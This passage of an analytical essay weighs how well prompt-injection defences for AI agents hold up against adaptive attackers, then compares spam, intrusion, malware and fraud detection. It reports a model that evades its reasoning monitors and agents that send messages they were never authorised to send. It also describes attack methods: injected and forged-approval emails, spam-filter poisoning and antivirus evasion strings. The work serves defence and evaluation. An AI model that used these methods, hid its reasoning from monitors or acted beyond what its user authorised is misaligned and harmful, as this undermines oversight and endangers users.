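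Other designs make the same trade-off more bluntly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) reviews a paper by eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. The paper describes patterns that deliberately stop an agent from solving arbitrary tasks. Willison highlights its central rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger any action with consequences.

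### What the 2026 guidance recommends

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published in June by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, broadly accepts this view. It advises against relying on detection alone and recommends fixed limits outside the model's reasoning, such as a list of permitted tools, that no text can override. The same injected instruction may do little harm in a tightly closed environment but cause a serious leak if the agent can read stored passwords. The Forum also recommends that agents ask for confirmation before irreversible steps. It treats filters and training as useful additions, because fixed limits alone may reduce an agent's usefulness too much.

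Government agencies are stricter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, released the guidance on 1 May. Its main recommendations are:

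- An agent should get the fewest privileges its task requires, for the shortest time.
- A person should approve any action with a high cost of error, such as deleting important records, and the designers should decide which actions those are, not the agent.
- Agents should have no ability to rewrite the logs of what they did.
- Until standards mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

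The agencies illustrate the first point with an imaginary company that lets an agent handle purchasing and gives it wide access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits all of the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments. Discovery is delayed because the agent's identity is genuine and the logs look normal. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an August guide for companies, similarly distinguishes holding a valid credential from having authority for a particular action.

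Low-risk tasks can also go wrong. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant booked classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it couldn't undo the removal. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and booking a gym class is normally harmless, so the problem lay in the permissions, which let one customer's assistant change another customer's place.

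All these limits depend on the software that enforces them. The agencies recommend regular tests of whether an agent can get past its own barriers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which shows that this is a practical concern, at least for models with strong hacking skills.

### What the restrictions cost

Many of the most useful agents need all three powers. A mail assistant has to read messages from strangers, search old mail and send replies. Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, thinks people don't yet appreciate how much this restricts the use of agents. Meta concedes that some highly sought-after uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background jobs where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

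One reply is that designers can narrow a power without removing it. Suppose 80 percent of a user's replies go to people the user has written to before. The assistant can send those itself and leave the other 20 percent as drafts, which keeps most of the convenience. This reduces the risk but does not eliminate it, because an attacker who controls a known contact's account could still get the assistant to send a reply.

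Designs like CaMeL go further, but only for tasks whose steps the user's request already determines, such as "Send Julie a summary of the applications." That excludes "Read my manager's email and do what she asks," because the planning model would have to read the email to know what to do. The user could declare the manager a trusted sender, but this fails if someone breaks into the manager's account.

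Human approval covers the remaining cases in principle. In practice, the Frontier Model Forum worries that people will click through requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. If an assistant asks about 200 actions a day and each takes ten seconds to check, its owner spends 33 minutes a day on approvals. An owner who properly reads only one request in 20 will let 95 percent of malicious ones through. If the assistant asked only about the day's two irreversible actions, checking them would take 20 seconds, and the owner would be more likely to read the requests properly. Some products are already moving towards fewer interruptions. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several plans for its coding agent, Claude Code, in 2026.

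A user might also reasonably accept the risk. If a mail assistant saves $20 worth of time a day and a successful attack would cost $10,000, giving it all three powers is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful attack is below one in 500 per day. If 0.5 percent of attempts succeed, that allows one attempt every two and a half days, which may be more than most private people receive. Attackers have far more reason to write to a finance director whose mailbox could expose the company to a $1 million loss, and there the chance has to stay below one in 50,000 per day, which allows only one attempt every 250 days.

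## Can a model withstand an attacker who adapts?

The finance director's limit of one attempt every 250 days was based on the assumption that 0.5 percent of attempts succeed. If training cut that rate to 0.005 percent, the assistant could face an attempt every two and a half days at the same risk. The four views differ on whether a defender can count on such a reduction. If developers can harden a model against people who study it and adapt, defenders can use it for decisions that others have a reason to attack. Otherwise, defenders have to avoid using it for those decisions or put limits around it.

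### Why the image defences failed

In the 2010s, researchers published many defences against slightly altered images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers regularly broke even defences from leading conferences, using variants of simple attacks that were already public. In a single 2017 paper, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods of detecting altered images.

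Defences like these can look strong in their own papers because of how the developers test them. Let s(a, d) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defence d. A test with a fixed list of n known attacks measures the average,

(1/n) Σ s(aᵢ, d).

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it, so what counts is

max s(a, d),

taken over every attack that this person could find. An average can't exceed the maximum, so a fixed test can show that a defence is weak but never that it is strong. For example, say a filter stops 990 of 1,000 known attacks. The developer reports a success rate of 1 percent, but an attacker who discovers one of the other ten can use it every time.

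Training on a fixed list of alterations has the same flaw. According to Nasr and colleagues, image models trained on ready-made alterations quickly failed against adaptive attackers. Models gained meaningful protection when developers searched for the most damaging alterations throughout training, so that the model always practised against attacks on its current weaknesses. But this protection covered only the kinds of alteration that the developers had searched.

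Researchers working on image models had fast programs that reliably found strong attacks, so anyone could test a defence by running some code. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people still outperform them. A language model can therefore pass an automated test because the test is weak.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, a group of 14 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 recent defences. Some of these were meant to stop prompt injection. Others were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model. The researchers used four kinds of attacker, all of which try something, look at the result and revise:

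- a gradient method, which uses the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text (the researchers consider this one still unreliable for language);
- a second language model, which reinforcement learning trains to attack;
- a search program, which keeps the most promising attempts and varies them;
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

| Type of defence | Idea | Success of adaptive attacks |
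|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Extra wording reminds the model of its task or its rules | Over 95 percent against all three |
| Training (3) | The model learns from examples of attacks | 96 to 100 percent |
| Filters (4) | A separate detector screens what goes in or comes out | Over 90 percent against three, 71 percent against the fourth |
| Hidden checks (2) | The defender runs a secret test that an attack should disturb | 95 percent against one, every case against the other |

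Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. One defence, Meta SecAlign, let through 2 percent of the attacks in a standard fixed test but 96 percent of the attacks generated by the search program.

Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. Against one of the hidden checks, an attacker who knew nothing about it succeeded 76 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for one who knew exactly how it worked. People were the most successful attackers. In a selected set of scenarios, hundreds of participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the search program succeeded in 69 percent. Most individuals would have done much worse alone.

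A 95 percent success rate means that the attacker eventually found something that worked in 95 percent of the test cases, not that 95 percent of attempts succeeded. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, rather than how hard it was to break. In the filter tests, the attacker also saw the detector's confidence score, which a company doesn't have to reveal. A deployed service can also limit attempts and close accounts. None of the 12 defences restricts what an agent can do, unlike CaMeL and the Rule of Two.

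The paper is strong evidence that a near-zero attack success rate in a defence's own tests means little, but it is only weak evidence of how often attacks on a particular product will succeed. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of defence, since filters stop unsophisticated attackers. They also point out that no experiment can prove a defence robust; at most, it can show that determined attempts to break the defence failed.

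### What the impossibility argument proves

Experiments also can't prove that every future defence will fail, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) offer a theoretical argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. One of their examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden command. An assistant should pay only if the statement is true, but a defence that makes it ignore claims in emails will also block refunds that the head did approve.

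Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting, which vary with who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is and on what conditions it may pass. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five features to an agent's actions. An attacker can then get the agent to take a wrong action without giving it orders, by making a false statement about one of the features that would justify the action if it were true.

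The formal argument has three premises:

1. The agent can verify some of what it sees but not all of it.
2. There is one situation in which an action is right, and another in which it is wrong but an attacker has made everything look the same.
3. The agent decides on the basis of what it sees.

Let p be the probability that the agent acts. Since both situations look identical, p is the same in both. The agent wrongly acts in the attack with probability p, and it wrongly refuses in the honest case with probability 1 − p. The two add up to

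p + (1 − p) = 1,

so at least one of the errors has a probability of 50 percent or more. Training can make the agent more trusting or more suspicious, but it can't reduce the sum.

The paper claims only this as a theorem. It acknowledges that it doesn't prove such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and it argues only informally that such pairs will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

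The theorem also does not establish how often the dishonest situation occurs. Suppose a company receives 1,000 such refund requests a year for $200 each, and ten are forged. An assistant that pays them all loses $2,000, while one that refuses them all turns away 990 honest employees. Phoning the head of department about every request at $5 a call would cost $5,000, which is worthwhile only if more than 2.5 percent of requests are forged. The share of forgeries may rise above 1 percent once people learn that the assistant always pays.

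The proof applies equally to a human clerk who receives the same emails as the language model and can't phone anyone. The theorem is therefore a reason to let either of them phone the head of department, but not a reason to prefer the clerk.

The theorem also doesn't apply to attacks that have no honest counterpart. If a web page tells an assistant to send its owner's passwords to a stranger, there is hardly ever a good reason to comply, so a model that always refuses loses almost nothing. A model could resist every attack of this kind without contradicting the theorem.

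The argument assumes that the two situations look the same to the assistant, so it no longer applies if a trusted check reveals whether the action is right. A digital signature can show who sent a message, and the assistant can ask its user or look up the approval in the company's records. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing others. Limits on damage, such as a cap on refunds, work equally well whether or not the assistant can spot a forgery, because the theorem is about the number of errors, not the harm they cause.

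### How often the problem arises in tests

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested two detectors on 4,200 pairs of business emails they had written. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one version falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. The detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This isn't surprising, since they saw only the email and not what the user had authorised.

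In another test, a language model attacked an email assistant that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had never authorised the assistant to send anything, and the attacker had up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of the scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for emails written in advance. Its best emails also worked unchanged on three other models 63 to 93 percent of the time.

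However, the assistant's instructions were to send a message when that seemed appropriate, without asking the user first, which removed the most obvious check. The result is a serious warning about fully autonomous assistants, but it is weaker evidence about assistants that ask before sending.

Some failures happened without an attacker. In one experiment, a colleague's email combined a request the assistant was allowed to carry out with one it wasn't. GPT-5.2 sent the unauthorised message in 65 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6 percent. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12 percent, zero and zero. Most of these failures came from the lack of a clear instruction, which is much easier to fix than an inherent limit.

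Hardening can also make a model worse at handling some attacks. When the user had asked only for a summary, an ordinary Llama model replied to 54 percent of the emails containing false claims of permission, while the version with Meta SecAlign's training replied to 88 percent. When asked to flag suspicious emails, the hardened model flagged 55 percent of known injections and the ordinary one 90 percent. The researchers suggest that the training may have taught the model to suppress certain patterns of text without teaching it to identify who had authorised what.

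They expect attackers to rely more on false context as models learn to ignore blunt commands. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, provides some evidence that this shift hadn't yet happened in early 2026. Blunt commands to break the rules succeeded in 3.4 percent of about 50,000 attempts, the same rate as attacks hidden in legitimate-looking content, which were tried about 103,000 times.

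### The comparison with SQL injection

Security experts have seen a similar problem in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types text into a web form and the database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so the database cannot run the text.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the comparison is dangerous because it makes people expect an equally complete fix. He prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore mainly recommends fixed safeguards outside the model. He also passes on the rule that a model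 should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do.

He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection, and against lists of forbidden phrases, since there are endless ways to reword an attack. The history of SQL injection isn't reassuring either. That attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and although it has a complete solution, it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made it rare.

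He argues convincingly that training a model can't guarantee safety, but his argument doesn't establish how low the success rate of attacks can go. A parameterised query permanently blocks an attack, whereas training only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Still, an attack that works once in 100,000 attempts may be rare enough for many uses.

### What developers say

OpenAI agrees that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to online scams in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, a December 2025 post about the agent in its web browser. The company is still optimistic about making attacks steadily harder and more expensive.

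OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent. In one of the attacks it found, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks the model had found. This resembles the one method that worked for images, because the attacks keep changing as the agent does.

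OpenAI also claims an advantage over outsiders because its own attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which the company doesn't show to users. When an attempt fails, OpenAI's attacker can see how close it came and why, while an outsider may learn only that it failed. That should help OpenAI find weaknesses in fewer attempts. But OpenAI has to find every weakness before someone else finds one, and Anthropic says human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering new attacks.

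The advantage may also be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and that it leaves out more incriminating information. These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. They may not matter much for prompt injection, because a model fooled by a web page has no reason to hide anything.

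By March 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on the system around the model. Its post *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble attempts to deceive a person, and that detecting one can be as hard as detecting a lie. One attack, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. The post compares an agent to a customer service employee. Companies limit the refunds an employee can give because employees sometimes believe false stories. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reached a similar conclusion two months later. However, OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist deception better than a person.

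### Rates for one attempt and for many

Published success rates for single attack attempts are now very low. In OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, 3.77 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a rate of 0.21 percent for Astra. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, on which single attempts succeeded 0.5 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent against Claude Opus 5.

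The rates are considerably higher when the attacker gets 15 attempts at each Gray Swan scenario:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 percent | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 percent | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5 percent | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 percent | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 percent | Schneier on Security |
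| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0 percent | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5 percent | OpenAI |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice because Anthropic (whose figures Schneier on Security quotes) and OpenAI reported different results for it. Their tests evidently differed, so the table can't show whether Opus 5 is more robust than Astra. Comparing models within one company's report is safer, and in both reports the rate fell to about a third from one model to the next.

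The table also shows that resistance to one attacker doesn't automatically carry over to another. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and described the result as much more robust to prompt injection. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, the rate hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Sol in OpenAI's test (3.32 and 2.94 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*) but worse on Gray Swan's.

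Astra's improvement on Gray Swan's benchmark is therefore better evidence than its result against OpenAI's own attacker. But OpenAI ran that benchmark with a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release. Nobody had designed them to beat Astra, so the objection from Nasr and colleagues applies.

By comparison, in Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, an automated attacker that could revise its attempts broke about a third of the scenarios. The tasks were different and the attacker had many more attempts, so adaptation can't explain the whole difference from 2 percent. Still, someone who saw only the 2 percent figure would be too optimistic.

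The most favourable result comes from web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios when Opus 5 ran in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and it could be higher for real attackers because they don't choose their attacks at random.

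These gains already matter for ordinary users. If 0.2 percent of attempts succeed, the private user from the earlier example could tolerate one attempt a day instead of one every two and a half days. The finance director could still tolerate only one every 100 days, and an attacker after $1 million has good reason to try more often than that and to adapt.

### What would settle it

OpenAI and the sceptics agree that training alone offers no guarantee. They disagree about whether each new model will be harder to attack successfully than the last. Most existing tests don't measure this. In a May 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published success rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since added results for repeated attempts. It has also dropped two older tests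 because recent models nearly always pass them.

A better test would use adaptive attackers who don't work for the developer, and would give them the same budget against each new model. The test report would have to state the number of attempts, the computing power, the hours of human work, what the attackers knew, what they saw after each attempt and which safeguards were on. The attackers would have to fail about 15,000 times in a row to show, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 0.02 percent of attempts succeed, and the result would apply only to attackers of similar skill.

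The test should also include honest requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The theorem gives developers reason to worry about the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering honest requests.

The closest thing so far to a test against attackers who adapt is the public competition that Gray Swan ran with several developers and with government institutes from Britain and the United States. Gray Swan plans to repeat it every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, and also records whether an attack stays hidden from the user. The government institutes' involvement is useful because Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring, and so benefits if the problem looks serious.

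The most informative result would be how much it costs to break a model. Suppose equally skilled teams need $500 worth of work to find their first successful attack on one model, $5,000 for its successor and $50,000 for the one after that. If thieves can steal at most $5,000 from each customer, a bank could reasonably rely on the third model, even though someone can break it, as long as the bank stops each attack before it works on more than ten customers. If the cost stayed at $500 for all three models, the bank would have to rely on limits outside the model.

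## Can defenders correct errors faster than attackers find new ones?

A bank that can afford ten thefts per attack can use a breakable model if it finds and fixes each flaw quickly. People who put feedback first think defenders can often do this, while people who put gain first doubt it. Defenders have used learned models against spam, network intrusions, malware and card fraud for many years, so there is a long record to check.

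Let a be the number of days attackers need to find a new way past the model. Let d be the number of days the defender needs to notice it, collect correctly labelled examples and put a corrected model into use. If attackers start looking for a new method only when the old one stops working, each cycle lasts a + d days, and they get through for d of them. Their share of the time is

d / (a + d).

If attackers take three days to find a new method (a = 3) and the defender takes one day to correct the error (d = 1), attackers get through 25 percent of the time. If the defender takes 30 days, they get through 91 percent of the time. Attackers who prepare the next method while the current one still works get through d/a of the time, which is a third in the first case, and all of the time once d is as large as a. A defender who takes a month can still do well if each new attack takes a year to find.

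It makes sense to ask the same questions about each field: how attackers adapt, how soon true labels arrive, how soon the defender can change the model, and what anyone has measured.

### Spam filters and added words

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game with gains and losses for both sides. The spammer gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one unit for each added word, so adding up to about 20 words was worthwhile. The filter, a standard one, scored each word by how much more common it was in spam than in legitimate mail. It missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection, and all 481 after the spammer added the words that most helped them get through.

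The researchers then built a filter that accounts for this. For each incoming message, it works out which original spam messages a cost-minimising spammer would have changed into that message, and includes their probabilities in its calculation. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, it missed 164, compared with 408 for the ordinary filter. The filter had an unrealistic advantage because it was given the spammer's exact costs and method.

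When Dalvi and colleagues let spammers and the filter keep adapting to each other, the filter's performance alternated between two levels without reaching a stable state. Spammers dropped the words they had used heavily once the filter began treating them as suspicious. The next filter was trained on spam that lacked those words, so they became useful to spammers again. This is a reason for defenders to keep some old attacks in the training data.

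Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* tested the same kind of attack on filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. It measured how many added words it took to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Test messages the spammer sends first | Words needed, simpler filter | Words needed, more accurate filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 149 |
| 3,000 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
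| 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The more accurate filter missed 31 percent less spam when nobody was attacking, but a spammer who could test it needed far fewer words to get past it, because it relied more heavily on individual words and the best ones had a large effect. Sending 69,000 test messages is a lot of work for a spammer who wants to reach 1,000 mailboxes, but it is less than 1 percent of a campaign of ten million messages.

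Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Attacks that used test messages got between 63 and almost 100 percent of previously blocked spam past the filters. They then retrained the filters on another 5,000 messages, including spam altered in the same way, and gave these extra weight. After that, the filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attacks.

This result is impressive, but the spammer in the experiment kept using the same word lists after the retraining. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers find new lists (that d is smaller than a), which is the point in dispute.

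### When retraining helps the spammer

A filter that learns from new mail also learns from mail that attackers send. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that attack messages full of ordinary words could make SpamBayes misclassify 36 percent of legitimate messages, even when they made up only 1 percent of the training mail. The labels were correct, because the attack messages really were spam. A check on length might have caught them, since at 2 percent of the training mail they contained over six times as many words as all the other messages together.

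Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trains on each new message provisionally and rejects the message if the filter then does worse on known mail. In a small first test, the defence caught all of these broad attacks and rejected no ordinary spam. But it couldn't detect an attack meant to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, because that attack barely affects the filter's results on older mail. In a test with 300 attack messages and an inbox of 5,000, an attacker who could guess 30 percent of the words in the target message changed the verdict on 60 percent of the targets, though that figure is rough because there were only 20 targets.

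Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes another proposal, to treat words as neutral if an attacker could easily guess that the recipient uses them. The filter then relies more on words peculiar to the recipient, which are harder for strangers to guess. This works less well for a large provider that uses one filter for everybody.

Spammers do try to poison filters in practice. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, reports at least four large attempts on Gmail between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate in the hope of shifting the filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, recommends three precautions:

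- Limit how much any small group of users or addresses can contribute to the training data.
- Run the new model alongside the old one on the same traffic before relying on it, and look at where they differ.
- Keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages that every new model must classify correctly.

These checks take time, so they increase d a little, but they make the corrections more trustworthy. The fixed set should also help with the cycling that Dalvi and colleagues found, since a new model can't pass if it no longer detects an old attack. Bursztein doesn't report how the four attempts affected Gmail's error rate.

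### What mail providers report now

Email filtering has stayed useful despite all this. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of phishing and malware attempts. Microsoft's Defender filter misses 0.003 percent of malicious mail and wrongly blocks 0.001 percent of clean mail, according to company figures in Redmond Magazine's *New Email Security Transparency Dashboard for Office 365 Defender* (2025).

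These figures don't show that Microsoft's filter is better than Google's, since the companies may count differently. Both can count only the misses they learn about. Bulk attacks also dominate the averages. Suppose a provider receives a million malicious messages, ten of which somebody wrote individually for finance directors. If the filter misses those ten and catches everything else, its miss rate is 0.001 percent, but it has failed against the most dangerous senders.

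Part of the success comes from quick labels. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, a new language model blocked 20 percent more spam and reviewed 1,000 times more user reports each day than before. Users also reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Given the other changes, better filtering seems a likelier explanation for this drop than users becoming worse at recognising scams.

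According to Bursztein, Gmail also combines a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and other methods, so a spammer has to get the same message past all of them. The provider can limit how many tests a sender runs and delay its responses, which increases a.

Mail providers can also remove a message after delivering it, so a filter's mistake does no harm if it is corrected before the user opens the message. Microsoft (2026) calls this removal an increasingly critical backstop. In one of its benchmarks, Microsoft attributes 45 percent of such removals to Defender and 55 percent to other companies' products. For November 2025 to January 2026, it puts Defender's share at 70.8 percent. These appear to be shares of removed mail, so they don't show how much malicious mail stayed in the inbox.

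The benchmarks are also hard to compare over time because Microsoft changed what it counted as a missed threat for one group of competing products. At first, it counted a threat as missed if the product neither detected it before delivery nor removed it shortly afterwards. In its June 2026 report, it counted every threat the product failed to detect before delivery. Check Point, a competitor, objects in *Prevention Before the Inbox* that its product blocks mail before delivery by design, so comparing removals after delivery is misleading. Both companies sell competing products, so an independent test would be more convincing than either account.

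### Why intrusion detection was harder

Defenders of computer networks tried something similar with much less success. Many researchers built anomaly detectors, which learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag anything that departs from it. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why so few organisations used them on working networks, when machine learning was doing well at product recommendations, reading printed text and filtering spam. They gave several reasons:

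- Learned models are better at finding more of what they have already seen than at finding something new. A spam filter trains on both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector trains mostly on normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious.
- Errors cost more. A bad book recommendation costs a shop almost nothing, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.
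- An alarm shows that traffic is unusual, not that it is malicious. The analyst still has to work out what happened and what to do about it.
- Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network and over short periods, so there are plenty of harmless oddities to flag.
- Researchers had trouble testing their detectors. Real traffic contains private information that companies won't release, and the public data sets were old and artificial.

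Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, which adds to the second problem. Labels are also harder to get for intrusions than for spam, since mail users report spam that annoys them, while intruders try to avoid notice. If nobody notices an intruder for six months, the defender's d is at least six months, however quickly the software can retrain.

Sommer and Paxson's main advice was that defenders should decide which attacks a model needs to find and why machine learning suits them, rather than ask it to find anything malicious on a network. Google had such a narrow task in 2017, when the price of bitcoin soared and people began using stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to mine it on Google's cloud computers. Bursztein reports that an anomaly detector caught the change because a machine that starts mining uses its resources very differently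 from before.

The detector didn't need earlier examples of the attack, which seems to contradict the first reason in the list. But this task was unusually narrow, because a miner can't earn much without using the processor heavily, even if they disguise an account's name and origin.

By 2021, machine learning had become much more common in security products. *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) cites a security vendor's survey in which 82 percent of American, British and German businesses said they used a security product with machine learning, but Hoffman warns that companies also use the term for marketing. He found that the models mostly did fairly narrow jobs in support of human staff, which is close to what Sommer and Paxson had recommended.

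The older problems remain. *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix* (Biggio, 2024) comments on a review of ten years of research from leading security conferences. The review found unrepresentative data, wrong labels, unsuitable performance measures and neglect of how rare attacks are. Biggio concludes that applying machine learning in security is much harder than the published results suggest.

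### Malware and the age of the training data

According to Google, 63 percent of the malicious documents that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so a filter that only recognised yesterday's files would miss most of today's. Gmail's models must be able to recognise many new files, since Gmail blocked these, but the figure doesn't include any that got through.

Researchers can easily overlook this change when they test a detector. If they mix several years of files and split them at random, the model trains on some files that are newer than the test files, whereas a model in use can't be trained on files from the future. Biggio lists unsuitable splits between training and test data among the common mistakes.

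Suppose new families replace 30 percent of malware each month, and a model catches 99 percent of files from families it has seen but only 40 percent of the rest.

| Age of the newest training data | Share of malware caught |
|---|---|
| Random split, every family seen | 99 percent |
| One week | 94 percent |
| One month | 81 percent |
| Two months | 69 percent |
| Three months | 60 percent |

A single accuracy figure isn't very informative here. In this invented example, a company that retrains every week on correctly labelled files can keep the rate at 94 percent or above. If its analysts need two months to label new files, weekly retraining can't get the rate much above 69 percent.

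Antivirus products also often run on the customer's computer, so an attacker can buy a copy. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, describes how researchers took apart a highly accurate antivirus engine already in use. They found that its model strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files, and that adding such a string could get malware past it. The account fits researchers' 2019 disclosure of a way to bypass a product from the company Cylance.

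This resembles adding words to spam, except that anyone with a copy of an antivirus program can test files against it in private. The vendor may learn of a weakness only after someone has used it, and must then get a fix to every customer.

Hoffman also doubts that each correction improves the model overall. Adapting a model to one kind of deception usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and may also make it vulnerable to another kind of deception. If so, retraining doesn't steadily reduce the attacker's options. Lowd and Meek found no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs, but they tested only one kind of attack.

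Hoffman's two reports also give defenders some grounds for hope. Defenders can combine several models with conventional tools and keep people in charge of the updates. If a model isn't publicly available, attackers may have to break into the defender's systems well before the attack to find a flaw in the model. Hoffman worries most about defences that have to adapt on their own at large scale, where nobody has time to check each change. He presents the resulting race between states as a possible worst case and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

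### Card fraud and late complaints

Thieves also adapt to fraud models, for instance by splitting a large theft into small payments. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives this example as an illustration, not a measured result.

The bank's bigger difficulty is that labels arrive late. A cardholder has to notice a fraudulent payment and dispute it, and the bank may then reverse it in a chargeback. This can take weeks or months. Payments that the bank declined can't be labeled this way because they never lead to a chargeback.

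Late labels can make retraining misleading. Suppose 100 payments last week fit a new pattern, and 90 of them were fraudulent, but only 20 percent of the victims have complained so far. The bank has therefore recorded 18 frauds and 82 apparently good payments. A model retrained on those records would give the pattern an 18 percent chance of fraud when the true figure is 90 percent.

The bank can wait for more complaints, but the thieves will keep using the pattern in the meantime. Or, if it knows that 20 percent of victims usually complain within a week, it can correct for the delay by dividing 18 by 0.2, which gives the right answer of 90. But people are slower to notice small thefts. If only 10 percent of these victims complain within a week, the bank receives only nine complaints, divides by the same 0.2 and estimates 45. Thieves who switch to small payments therefore avoid suspicion at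 first and also delay the correction.

A bank can cut d from weeks to less than a day by asking customers to confirm unusual payments, including ones it would otherwise have declined.

### Models that look for software flaws

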